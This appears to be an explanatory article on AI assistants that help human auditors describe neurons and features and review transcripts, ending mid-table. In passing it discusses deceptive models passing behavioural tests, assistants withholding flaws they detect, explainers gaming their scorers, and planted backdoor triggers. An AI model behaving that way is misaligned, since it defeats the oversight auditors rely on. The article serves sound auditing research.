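# Using AI models to help human auditors describe neurons and summarise model behaviour

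## What an auditor has to read, and which parts an assistant could take over

In an AI audit, a person (the auditor) examines a trained model (the target model) to judge whether it is safe, or whether it behaves as its developer claims. The auditor can study the text the target model writes and the actions it takes. With enough access, the auditor can also study its internals, the numbers it computes between input and output, and can measure every one of them exactly. In an interview with Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, who then co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, compared this to owning a perfect brain scanner. However, the auditor does not have time to examine all of the model's behaviour and internals.

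GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by 2026 standards, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. At five minutes per neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost thirteen years to get through them all. Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 2.3 million neurons, according to Steinhardt in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*. Researchers also extract other units, called features, which can be even more numerous. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a network with room for 16 million features on the internals of GPT-4.

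Records of model behaviour are also long. Steinhardt mentions that one collection of transcripts can hold 400 million tokens, or about ten years of full-time reading. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated a single security incident at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

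An assistant is an AI model that does part of the auditor's work. Handing over the reading saves hours, but the quality of the audit then depends on how far the auditor can trust the assistant's reports, which varies greatly from job to job.

### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a whole word and sometimes part of one. The sentence "The train from Montreal reached Ottawa at noon." has nine tokens if each word and the full stop make one token. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is one position in such a list, so it has one activation per token. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so this sentence produces about 2.8 million neuron activations.

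To find out what a neuron does, an auditor looks at its activations over many texts. Suppose a neuron has the value 8 on "Montreal", 9 on "Ottawa" and 0 on the other seven tokens in a sentence. It might represent Canada, cities or the stops on a journey. OpenAI's researchers did once find a neuron that was active on text about Canada, but Leike pointed out to Filan that such a finding is only a correlation. To distinguish between the possible explanations, the auditor has to write new sentences, for instance with Lyon and Paris in place of Montreal and Ottawa, and check whether the neuron is still active.

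Often no single description fits a neuron. The same neuron may be active on Canadian place names and on recipes, which have nothing in common that a person can see. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Training pushes a network towards efficient computation, as Leike put it, and nothing in training favours neurons that match human concepts. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a network has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, and that most patterns are absent from any given text, so several can share the same neurons with little interference.

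For example, a layer of two neurons might represent Canada as the activations (1, 0), contract law as (0, 1) and recipes as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both Canada and recipes, so no single phrase describes it, but the two activations together still distinguish all three patterns. A text about Canadian contract law would be confused with recipes, because it produces (1, 1), which has the same direction as (0.7, 0.7). This does little harm if such texts are rare.

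In the toy case the natural thing to describe is the direction (0.7, 0.7), since neither neuron alone stands for recipes. A direction in activation space that stands for one pattern is a feature. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the general form. Let $h$ be the list of $D$ activations at one layer for one token. The SAE computes a much longer list $z$ of $K$ numbers and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

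$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$ while almost all entries of $z$ are zero. Gao and colleagues enforce this sparsity directly by keeping only the $k$ largest entries. In the common design, $g$ leaves its input unchanged, so $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of a few columns of $W_d$, plus an offset. Each column is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's activation. For the token "Montreal", we would hope to see an active Canada feature, perhaps a city feature, and few others.

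An SAE makes the units easier to read but also gives the auditor many more of them, because $K$ is far larger than $D$. Each feature is an unnamed column of numbers, and somebody has to work out what it stands for. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, gives two machine-written descriptions of one feature in GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 described it as phrases about inclusivity and a sense of togetherness or unity, and GPT-4o-mini described it as discussions of inclusivity. A football coach's speech about team spirit fits only the first description. The disagreement is small, but an auditor who has only one of the descriptions cannot know about it.

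An auditor studies a model's behaviour by reading transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the model's messages, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and any reasoning it writes down. Suppose the sentence about the train is an agent's final answer to a user who asked when a colleague would arrive. The transcript shows whether the agent looked up the timetable or invented the time, which the auditor couldn't tell from the answer alone.

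### Proposals for handing over the reading

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made an early, concrete proposal in *Automating Auditing* (2021). It begins with a three-person game, adapted from one that an interpretability team at OpenAI had been playing. A judge writes down how a language model ought to behave. An attacker alters a model to violate this specification as badly as they think they can without being noticed. An auditor receives the altered model and its internals, but not the training data or the original model, and has to describe what is wrong. The judge then compares the description with what the attacker did. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains in false facts about national capitals, and the auditor finds them by inspecting the parts of the network that store facts. With a planted-behaviour model like this, the auditor's description can be checked against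 a known right answer, which is rarely available in an audit.

Hubinger wanted to automate the auditor in stages. At first, models would only assist human auditors, with tasks such as describing what particular neurons do and summarising how the target model performs across a large dataset. Eventually, a single model would take in a target model and write the whole audit. It would learn from altered models paired with correct findings, and later from human scores.

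Hubinger wanted this because models might be deceptive. A deceptive model can choose its outputs to do well on any behavioural test, and some failures appear only on inputs that nobody can construct beforehand, so the auditor has to understand the computation itself. Hubinger distinguished best-case transparency, which means understanding some things about a model very well, from worst-case transparency, which concerns how well people understand everything about it. Most interpretability tools in 2021 were meant for best-case transparency. He suspected that scaling them up would require help from trained models.

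One weakness of the game is its specification. If the judge asks for text written "the same way an average human on the internet would" write it, every model fails in countless ways, and an auditor can report a genuine defect that the attacker never planted. Automation adds a second weakness, because an automated auditor trained on many alterations of one base model may simply memorise the base model and list the differences, which would not work on a model nobody has seen before. Hubinger raised this second problem himself and thought it would be easy to test for.

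OpenAI's main alignment method relied on people rating a model's work, which they cannot do when the work is too hard for them to evaluate. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) therefore proposed training models to assist human evaluation, and eventually to do alignment research themselves. The proposal assumes that evaluating research is much easier than producing it. Some early evidence suggested that models could assist evaluation, since people found on average 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critical comments.

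In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly on OpenAI's own measure. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made automated interpretability part of a larger plan. OpenAI would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, validate it by automating the search for problematic behaviour and internals, and then test the whole procedure on deliberately misaligned models.

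Leike told Filan that a useful method has to work at the level of single neurons, to catch every detail, and also cover the whole model, because everything in the network is connected. Existing methods mostly did one or the other. He saw automation as the way to extend the detailed work to millions of units once people had learned to do it. He also wanted these checks kept out of training so that they would give an independent signal. A system selected for passing a check may learn to pass it without having the property the check was meant to detect. The broader ambition of automating alignment work has outlasted that plan. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help to build their successors can also speed up alignment research.

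Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, thinks AI assistants for oversight should be trained for that purpose alone. If oversight depends on general-purpose assistants, he argues, it will become superhuman only when general AI systems do, which is too late. Because models' abilities are uneven, a model may also be better at performing a task than at helping a person supervise it. AI systems have improved fastest where training data is plentiful, and oversight has plenty because every run of a model produces text and activations. Most oversight tasks are also hard to solve but easy to verify. For example, it takes a long search to find a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program, but anyone competent can then confirm the finding. Results that can be confirmed automatically can serve as a training reward.

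Steinhardt's main evidence is an explainer, an assistant that writes descriptions of neurons. His group fine-tuned it from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and it outperformed the far larger GPT-4. In the abstract of his talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt rates its descriptions as at or slightly above human quality. If small specialised models suffice, universities and independent groups can build them without the conflict of interest of a company that assesses its own product. Leike, who was working at such a company, had conceded to Filan that an audit needs to be independent of the lab and that his team was not well placed to perform one.

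In a second post, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt proposes training an assistant at large scale on a task it can do well only if it has learned something about the target model's internals. What the assistant has learned must pass through a channel that people can inspect. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), that channel is a short list of concepts between the activations and the answers.

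Readers of the first post questioned Steinhardt about the reward. One suspected that an explainer trained against a judge model learns to write what sounds good to the judge. Steinhardt replied that the score measures how well a description predicts real activations, but he conceded that the explainer probably gains something by phrasing its descriptions to suit the language model that makes the predictions. Readers also asked the harder question of what happens when verification is difficult, as when cheating fools expert programmers or a model quietly underperforms on safety research. Steinhardt answered that complex behaviour should break down into simpler concepts, each of which an assistant can verify. He may be right, but this is a hope about future systems. The comparison with GPT-4 covers a general model from 2023 on one task that happens to have an exact score, so it is weak evidence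 about whether a small trained assistant would beat the general models of 2026 at reading transcripts.

### The separate jobs

Steinhardt sorts oversight work by the question it asks (what happened, what could have happened, why it happened) and by the material it examines (behaviour, internals, training data). For planning an audit, it is more useful to list the tasks an auditor might hand to an assistant, what each task requires, and how to detect the assistant's mistakes.

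| Job | Input | Output | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a unit | Passages of text with the activation of one neuron or feature on each token | A short description of what makes the unit active | Predict the unit's activations on new text from the description alone, then compare with the real ones; edit a passage and see whether the unit goes quiet |
| Read an activation | The activations at one or more tokens, sometimes with a question | An answer, or a passage of text, about what the activations contain | Use cases with a known answer; rebuild the activation from the text; change the activation and see whether behaviour changes as the text implies |
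| Flag a transcript | One transcript and a written criterion | A flag or a score, with the passages that support it | Read those passages; mix in transcripts with known misconduct; read a random sample of what the assistant passed over |
| Summarise many transcripts | A whole collection and a question about it | A list of patterns, with counts and examples | Follow each example back to its transcript; count by hand in a random sample |
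| Run an investigation | The target model, a set of tools and a brief | A report with findings and evidence | Repeat the experiments; run the same assistant on planted-behaviour models |

Neuron descriptions are the easiest to check, transcript summaries are harder, and investigations are the hardest. A neuron description is a claim about numbers the auditor already has on disk, so a machine can score thousands of descriptions without anybody reading them. EleutherAI, an open research group, uses a scoring method called detection that needs little compute. A model receives a feature's description and a few passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. For a summary of a thousand transcripts, the stored data can't settle whether the most important one was left out. Investigations are harder still to check because the assistant also decides which experiments to run, and its report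 can be accurate throughout but address a question that didn't matter.

### Prompted and trained assistants

An auditor can get an assistant for any of these jobs in two ways. One is to prompt a general model, giving it instructions and the material as ordinary input. For a neuron, this means turning activations into text. The format that Lee and colleagues set out to improve lists every token beside its value, so the train sentence would become a column with "Montreal" and 8 on one line, "reached" and 0 on the next. A prompted model can also use tools. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, which gives GPT-4V tools for studying neurons. The model can retrieve the images that activate a neuron most, have other software generate or edit an image, look at the new activations and plan another experiment.

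Prompting needs no training, and prompted assistants improve whenever a better general model appears, which was a large part of the method's appeal to OpenAI in 2023. But it only works with material the model can already read. The activations at a single token are thousands of raw numbers, and Steinhardt notes that language models never trained on such data. A trained assistant can take activations directly because its weights have been adjusted for the job. Training requires a large set of examples and a score to train towards, and it does not improve anything the score fails to measure.

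Any assistant may confabulate, that is, make a fluent claim that its evidence does not support. An auditor can check a prompted model's claim about a transcript by reading the same transcript, but can only test a trained model's claim about a vector of activations indirectly, because the vector is not readable.

### Suggesting and certifying

An auditor can use an assistant's output as a suggestion of where to look, then examine the neuron or transcript and reach a verdict on that evidence. The auditor can also accept the output itself as a finding, without checking the evidence. Whether a statement such as "Transcript 412 contains an attempt to delete logs" is a suggestion or a finding depends on whether the auditor then reads the transcript.

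Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and that the assistant finds eight of them (80% recall) but wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones (a 5% false-positive rate). The auditor then has 58 flagged transcripts to read instead of 1,000. Only 14% of the flags are correct (the assistant's precision), but they are still very useful as suggestions of what to read. If the auditor concluded that the other 942 transcripts were clean, however, they would be wrong about two of them. Reading a random 100 of the 942 as a safeguard would miss both about four times in five.

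"Hard to find, easy to verify" is therefore true only of claims that something is present. An auditor can verify that a transcript contains misconduct by reading it, but verifying that the rest contain none means reading them all. Most safety verdicts are claims of absence, and Hubinger's worst-case transparency also requires showing absence. An auditor who reads only what the assistant flags has accepted its judgement on everything else, so the assistant ends up certifying those transcripts without anyone having decided that it should. OpenAI warned in its 2022 document that this sort of assistance can amplify even subtle biases and flaws in the assistant.

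How much an auditor must take on trust also depends on what the auditor knows. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes a system that would let experts in fields such as medicine question a model, receive explanations in their field's terms and order corrections, without knowing how AI systems work internally. These experts could judge the target model's behaviour better than most engineers, but they would largely have to trust explanations of its internals.

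Leike described to Filan one way to measure what an assistant leaves out. Researchers take a piece of work, plant a subtle flaw in a copy, and train a model to tell the two versions apart. Then they ask the model for an ordinary critique of the flawed copy and count how often it mentions the flaw. If the model picks out the flawed copy far more often than its critiques mention the flaw, it is detecting flaws that it doesn't report to the person relying on it.

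## Writing a description of a neuron or feature

The usual way to describe a neuron is to show an assistant passages on which the neuron is active and ask what they have in common. The current form of this procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI tried to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL with GPT-4. A model predicts the neuron's activations from the description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

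Later teams have changed almost every step of this procedure, and some of the changes matter more than the choice of explainer.

### Choosing the passages

The auditor first runs the target model on a corpus and stores each neuron's activation on each token. The explainer is only shown patterns that occur in this corpus, so the corpus should resemble the text the target model handles in use. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model first trained on web pages, so they combined a million logged chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. They cut the text into short pieces and put the opening of a chat before each web passage so that the model would process the passage as a user's message.

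The auditor then has to pick a handful of passages for the explainer. Most teams take the strongest. If $\phi_t(d)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$ of passage $d$, they rank the passages by

$$\max_t \phi_t(d)$$

and keep the top few. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random passage would usually show the explainer a row of values near zero. Bills and colleagues found that strong passages led to better descriptions than random ones, according to Bau Lab. They did best with only the five strongest, and adding weaker activations lowered the scores, as Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) report in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*.

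However, the strongest passages may show only a small part of what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 9 on Canadian cities and 4 on recipes. The top twenty passages are all about Canada, so the explainer never sees a recipe. An auditor who wants to know why the model did something strange with a recipe would dismiss this neuron as irrelevant. Choi and colleagues found that some neurons that contributed heavily to a behaviour had activations outside the top percentile at the time, so their descriptions might not have covered the relevant text.

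The alternative is to sample passages from across the neuron's whole range of activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as typical practice for SAE features, although features may need it less than neurons do. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) suggests that a feature is more likely to stand for one thing, so its strongest inputs describe it better. I would not read too much into the lower scores that Bills and colleagues got from weaker activations, because their test was made up mainly of passages that activated the neuron strongly, and a description could gain little by covering the others.

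Neurons in Llama models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so Choi and colleagues wrote two descriptions for each. One neuron would look like an ordinary geography neuron if judged only by its positive values or only by its negative ones. It is most negative on passages about Puget Sound, Portland and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and most positive on passages that mention the eastern Sierra, beers from the east coast and, in one case, a timestamp with the US Eastern time offset.

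### Marking the active tokens and writing the prompt

The explainer's prompt also has to show which tokens in each passage were active. Bills and colleagues listed every token beside its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Choi and colleagues suspected that this broke up the text too much for a model to read easily, so they left the passage intact and put double braces around the most active tokens. This raised the average score over 2,000 neurons. EleutherAI uses angle brackets in much the same way. In one of its examples, the brackets enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which makes it clear that the feature responds to idioms.

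Marking the active tokens discards how strongly each one was active, and it can produce a worse description of an individual neuron. Lee and colleagues show descriptions of the same neurons under five prompt formats. For neuron 541 in layer 5, the original list of tokens and values led to "words ending in 'amy'", rated 4.2. A format that only highlighted the active tokens led to "adjectives related to texture", rated 2.6. Presumably the passages contained words such as "creamy" and "foamy", and the explainer described their meaning when the neuron was responding to their spelling.

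The instructions to the explainer include some facts about how the target model works. The prompts in *ADAG* (2026), a method for describing groups of units that work together, include a warning that an activation cannot depend on later words in the text. Without it, an explainer may describe a neuron by what follows the active token.

*ADAG* uses a separate prompt to ask which continuations the neuron contributes to, a question that the original method leaves out. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It may make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it may help count sentences, and the passages on which it is active look the same in both cases. In May 2025, Neuronpedia changed its version of OpenAI's prompt to include the tokens that the unit promotes most and to tell the explainer to leave out padding such as "phrases related to".

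Choi and colleagues found that two standard ways to improve a prompt made neuron descriptions worse: giving several worked examples instead of one, and asking the explainer to reason step by step. They generated many candidates per neuron and kept the best, and they suspect that both changes made the candidates too similar. This can't be the whole explanation, because additional worked examples also made descriptions worse when they generated only one candidate.

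The choice of explainer can change the description. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4 Turbo describes the first neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small as active on "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5, using the same prompting method, describes it as active on mentions of a particular basketball player and on runs of repeated numerals. Neither description has a score. An auditor who searched the catalogue for neurons about places would find this one only through GPT-4 Turbo's description.

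### Revising against counterexamples

First drafts tend to be too broad because the explainer is given only passages that activate the neuron. If every passage mentions a Canadian city, the passages don't show whether the neuron responds to Canadian cities, to cities in general or to any place. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical result, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", which would fit much of the text on the internet.

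Bills and colleagues added a revision step to deal with this. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples, the researchers ran GPT-2 on them, and GPT-4 revised its description based on the resulting activations. For the cities neuron, GPT-4 might propose a sentence about Lyon. If the neuron does not activate, "cities" is wrong, but "Canadian cities" could still be right. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that revision raised the scores but did not say by how much.

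Counterexamples are of little use unless they are close to the real cases. A sentence about Seattle might rule out a wrong description, but one about tax law rules out almost nothing. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore search for sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They report that these near misses expose bad descriptions more effectively. They also have the explainer write each description in several components, so that it does not have to fit two unrelated meanings into one phrase, and they explore revisions as a branching tree.

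An assistant can also run this cycle by itself. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent forms a hypothesis about a feature of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It then writes test passages, 24 by default: some that should activate the feature, some that should not, some borderline and some deliberately misleading. It runs them through the SAE, computes its accuracy for each type and refines the hypothesis.

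MAIA, the agent that studies vision models by generating and editing images, works in a similar way. Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues presented it in 2024. It starts from a question, such as what a given neuron responds to. Its later prompts include a log of each experiment, so it can build on earlier results. If a neuron is active on photographs of dogs in snow, MAIA could generate a dog on a beach and an empty snowfield and check which one keeps the neuron active. The images that activate the neuron most strongly can't show whether the dog or the snow matters if the two always appear together.

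Bau Lab describes a fairly careful test of MAIA's descriptions. The researchers collected descriptions of a neuron from MAIA, from an older one-step method called MILAN, and from people with the same tools as MAIA. From each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. Another copy of GPT-4 then used each description to pick which of the 42 prompts would produce the images that activate the neuron most and least, and the researchers measured the neuron's activations on the resulting images. They also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. For those neurons, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and marginally preferred them to people's.

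Experiments take more work than reading stored passages, because each round needs new inputs and another run of the target model. With millions of features to describe, an auditor can probably make only one pass over the stored passages. It makes sense to look for counterexamples only for the features on which the audit's conclusions depend.

### Why most of the 2023 descriptions scored badly

Choi and colleagues cite an average score of only 0.151 for Bills and colleagues' descriptions. OpenAI says that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, but gives no figure. People's descriptions also scored low, as Pichat and colleagues note, so a better explainer could have solved only part of the problem.

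Much of the remaining shortfall in scores comes from the neurons themselves, since no short description of a polysemantic neuron can score well. Bills and colleagues tested this by looking for directions in activation space that would be easier to describe. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to match the activations predicted from the description, and repeated the process. Bau Lab reports that in layer 10 these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The explainer and the scoring were the same for both, so this is good evidence that the neurons were the main obstacle. It does not show that GPT-2 computes with those directions, since the search selected them for being easy to describe.

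SASC, another method that Bau Lab covers, gives similar evidence from artificial units. It finds the short phrases in a set of reference texts that activate a unit most, and has a language model summarise them. Its developers tested it on units built to measure how close a text is to a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered the right description for 88% of these units, and for about 67% with a lot of added noise or restricted reference texts. Bau Lab suspects these figures are somewhat inflated, because the reference texts came from the same dataset as the known phrases.

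Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger target models. OpenAI also found that most of the neurons with high scores were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 failed to understand many of the interesting ones. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives an example of a neuron that GPT-4 described correctly, neuron 131 in layer 5, which is active on citations. The activity of the neurons that people found more striking often depends on context. Pichat and colleagues list one that is active on "together" only after "get", and one that is active where a sequence breaks its own pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5.

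People found many of the non-trivial neurons by hand. In their contribution statement, Bills and colleagues credit one researcher with finding many of them by comparing neurons with token baselines, which predict a neuron's activation from the current token alone. If the baseline predicts a neuron's activation badly, the neuron probably depends on context and is worth a closer look. An auditor can run this comparison on every neuron without using an explainer model.

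### One neuron from passages to description

Choi and colleagues improved the descriptions mainly by asking for many and keeping the best. Their example is neuron 8883 in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The passages that activate it most strongly include a shareholder notice in capital letters, a Russian reply about datasets, a bug report for the Fedora operating system and an Italian sentence about dark matter. Their subjects are unrelated, but each passage contains a word with an *a* followed by a *b*, or the Cyrillic equivalents: "ABLE" in the notice, "наборов" in the Russian reply, "NOTABUG" in the bug report and "stabilito" in the Italian sentence.

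GPT-4o-mini received 10 to 20 passages at a time, with the active tokens marked, and wrote several candidate descriptions. The passages and the worked example in the prompt varied between attempts. A second model then scored every candidate on the 20 passages with the strongest activations from a separate part of the corpus, and on five random passages to penalise overly broad descriptions.

| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
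|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with specific capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 |

Most of the failures are easy to understand. The bug report and the shareholder notice do look like official documentation, and a model shown the fragment "stab" in "stable" may well produce a description about stability. With a single attempt, the auditor could easily have received one of these wrong descriptions, written as confidently as the right one.

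The winning description still needs work. It lists examples rather than giving a rule, and two of its items, "aty" and "EB", don't contain "ab". They may be real exceptions or noise. An auditor could shorten the description to "the letters *ab* within a word, in more than one alphabet", then test "cabin" against "capital", and "EB" on its own. The shortened description would still not cover the neuron's effect on the model's output.

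### Training an explainer on the best candidates

Generating dozens of candidate descriptions for every neuron takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues trained a model to write a good one in fewer attempts. For 2,000 neurons, they had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates for each set of passages, kept the best, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce it directly from the passages. The original model needed about 150 candidates to match the fine-tuned one's results with 50.

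They then used the trained model, with 25 candidates each time, to describe the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o-mini version that had produced those descriptions.

The whole catalogue cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. A person wrote descriptions for comparison and took 3.6 minutes per neuron.

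For the comparison, four experts first tried the task, and the one with the most consistently high scores (an author of the study) described 100 neurons. The machine descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the machine scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The scoring model was trained on machine-written descriptions, which might favour them, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with a model that wasn't. The machine descriptions still scored higher, but by a smaller margin (0.38 to 0.34).

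I think this shows that the whole procedure can match a competent person on this score, which is useful, but not that the explainer understands neurons better than a person does. The explainer made 25 attempts per neuron, and the highest-scoring one was kept, while the expert made about three. The expert was also compared only with the trained GPT-4o-mini, not with the 8-billion-parameter model on which Steinhardt's case for small specialised assistants rests.

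Like Steinhardt's readers, Choi and colleagues worry that the score may favour wording that suits the scoring model but is less clear to a person. They also found neurons that had descriptions about the Bible but were active on unrelated text. Someone who wants to edit the model's behaviour needs to know where a neuron is inactive as much as where it is active.

### Training a model to describe its own features

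An explainer can also work without passages. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give it the feature's direction itself. They insert the vector $v$ into the explainer's input in the place where a word would normally go, and ask what kind of text activates it. Training adjusts the explainer to make a reference description $E$ as likely as possible:

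$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p(E \mid \Pi_\ell v, \ell)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer the direction comes from. The learned conversion $\Pi_\ell$ is needed only when the explainer's internal vectors differ in size from the target's. The directions were SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, and the reference descriptions came from Neuronpedia.

Describing features was one of three tasks, and Li and colleagues trained separate explainers for each. The second was to predict the result of an intervention. For example, the target model processes "Paris is the capital of" with some activations copied from the same sentence about Rome, and the explainer has to say whether the target's answer changes and, if so, to what. The third was to predict the effect of removing part of the input. For example, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: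 B", and the explainer has to say whether the answer would change without the hint. Li and colleagues obtained exact answers for the second and third tasks by running the experiments.

The study tested whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning that a fine-tuned copy of the target model explains the target better than a different model with the same training does. The table gives some of the results for features. The first column of figures is a judge model's rating of how well the explainer's output matches the reference description. The second is the prediction score on complete activations, which were not in the explainers' training data.

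| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference | Score on complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (another developer's model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion trained from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
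| No explainer, copy the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target does better than both Qwen and a relative almost nine times its size, and the gap is largest on complete activations. The target also does better on the other two tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen predicted the intervention outcome exactly in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for Llama. For removed hints, the figures were 83% and 58%. An untrained Qwen scored 5% and 9% on these two tasks, so a model can't report on its own workings without training, whatever access it has to them.

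"Privileged access" somewhat overstates this advantage, though. The previous version of Llama describes the target as well as the target describes itself, and the 70-billion-parameter model improves greatly once it has a good conversion between its activations and the target's. Li and colleagues conclude that the explainer does well when its activations resemble the target's. The advantage seems to come from internal representations that closely related models share, so I see no need to suppose any special self-knowledge.

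The saving in data is the more useful result. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, the self-explaining Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on four measures. Copying the most similar feature's description did roughly as well using the full set. With the same 0.8%, Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final performance, which was lower than Llama's. An auditor could therefore carefully describe about a thousand features per layer, with counterexamples, and train a copy of the target model on those descriptions to describe the rest.

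The explainer is trained on descriptions that an assistant wrote from passages, so it may also learn that assistant's tendencies, such as favouring broad topics. Some of the errors seem to average out, since the explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher than the reference ones (45.1 against 43.3). If the auditor suspects the target of deception, a copy of the target is a questionable choice of assistant. Using the target's previous version reduces this problem with little loss of accuracy, although both versions may have the same fault. Li and colleagues say that anyone using such descriptions where the stakes are high must check them against experiments on the model.

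### Trained describers in 2026

Two methods from the summer of 2026 extend this training. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better of two answers, guided by the feature's activations. Neuronpedia had described one feature as concerned with web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The trained explainer narrowed the description to the Dart programming language and named particular objects in Dart code, and texts written from this version activated the feature strongly. Another feature, which Neuronpedia had described as third-person singular verbs, turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

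*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature from its direction, as Li and colleagues do. For a feature whose strongest token is consistently "forever", it gives the description "forever", while Neuronpedia gives "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Checking whether the feature activates on a sentence about an enduring friendship would show which description is right.

In three of these cases, the older description names a topic or a grammatical class, but the feature responds to something much narrower. One would expect this fault from an explainer that saw passages that strongly activated the feature and no counterexamples. The developers of the competing methods picked these cases as illustrations, so they show what a trained describer can correct but not how often it does.

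Models trained to write descriptions have not replaced prompting a general language model. As of October 2026, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* still describes the typical pipeline as one in which a general language model reads a handful of sampled documents and writes a description of 10 to 20 tokens. Prompting works with any language model, and the auditor can look at the same passages the model read.

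Working from the direction could help safety audits in a way that better prompts can't. If a developer or an attacker has trained a model to misbehave on a rare trigger phrase, the corpus may not contain that phrase, and the explainer would have no passage to read. The feature's direction exists even if nobody has found the text that activates it. A describer trained on ordinary features might still fail on this kind of feature, and testing it on models with planted behaviours would be a good way to find out.

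## Testing whether a neuron description is right

An auditor can test a description by using it to predict activations on passages the explainer never saw. The choice of these passages usually matters more than the scoring method, and many wrong descriptions score highly on the common choices.

### Predicting the activation on every token

OpenAI scored its descriptions of GPT-2 neurons using a test called simulation. A second model, the simulator, uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, from 0 to 10, without seeing the real activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For the passage "Flights to Ottawa cross Ontario", a simulator given the explainer's description "Canadian cities" should predict a high activation only on "Ottawa", while one given "Canadian places" should predict high activations on both "Ottawa" and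 "Ontario".

| | Flights | to | Ottawa | cross | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated from "Canadian cities" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
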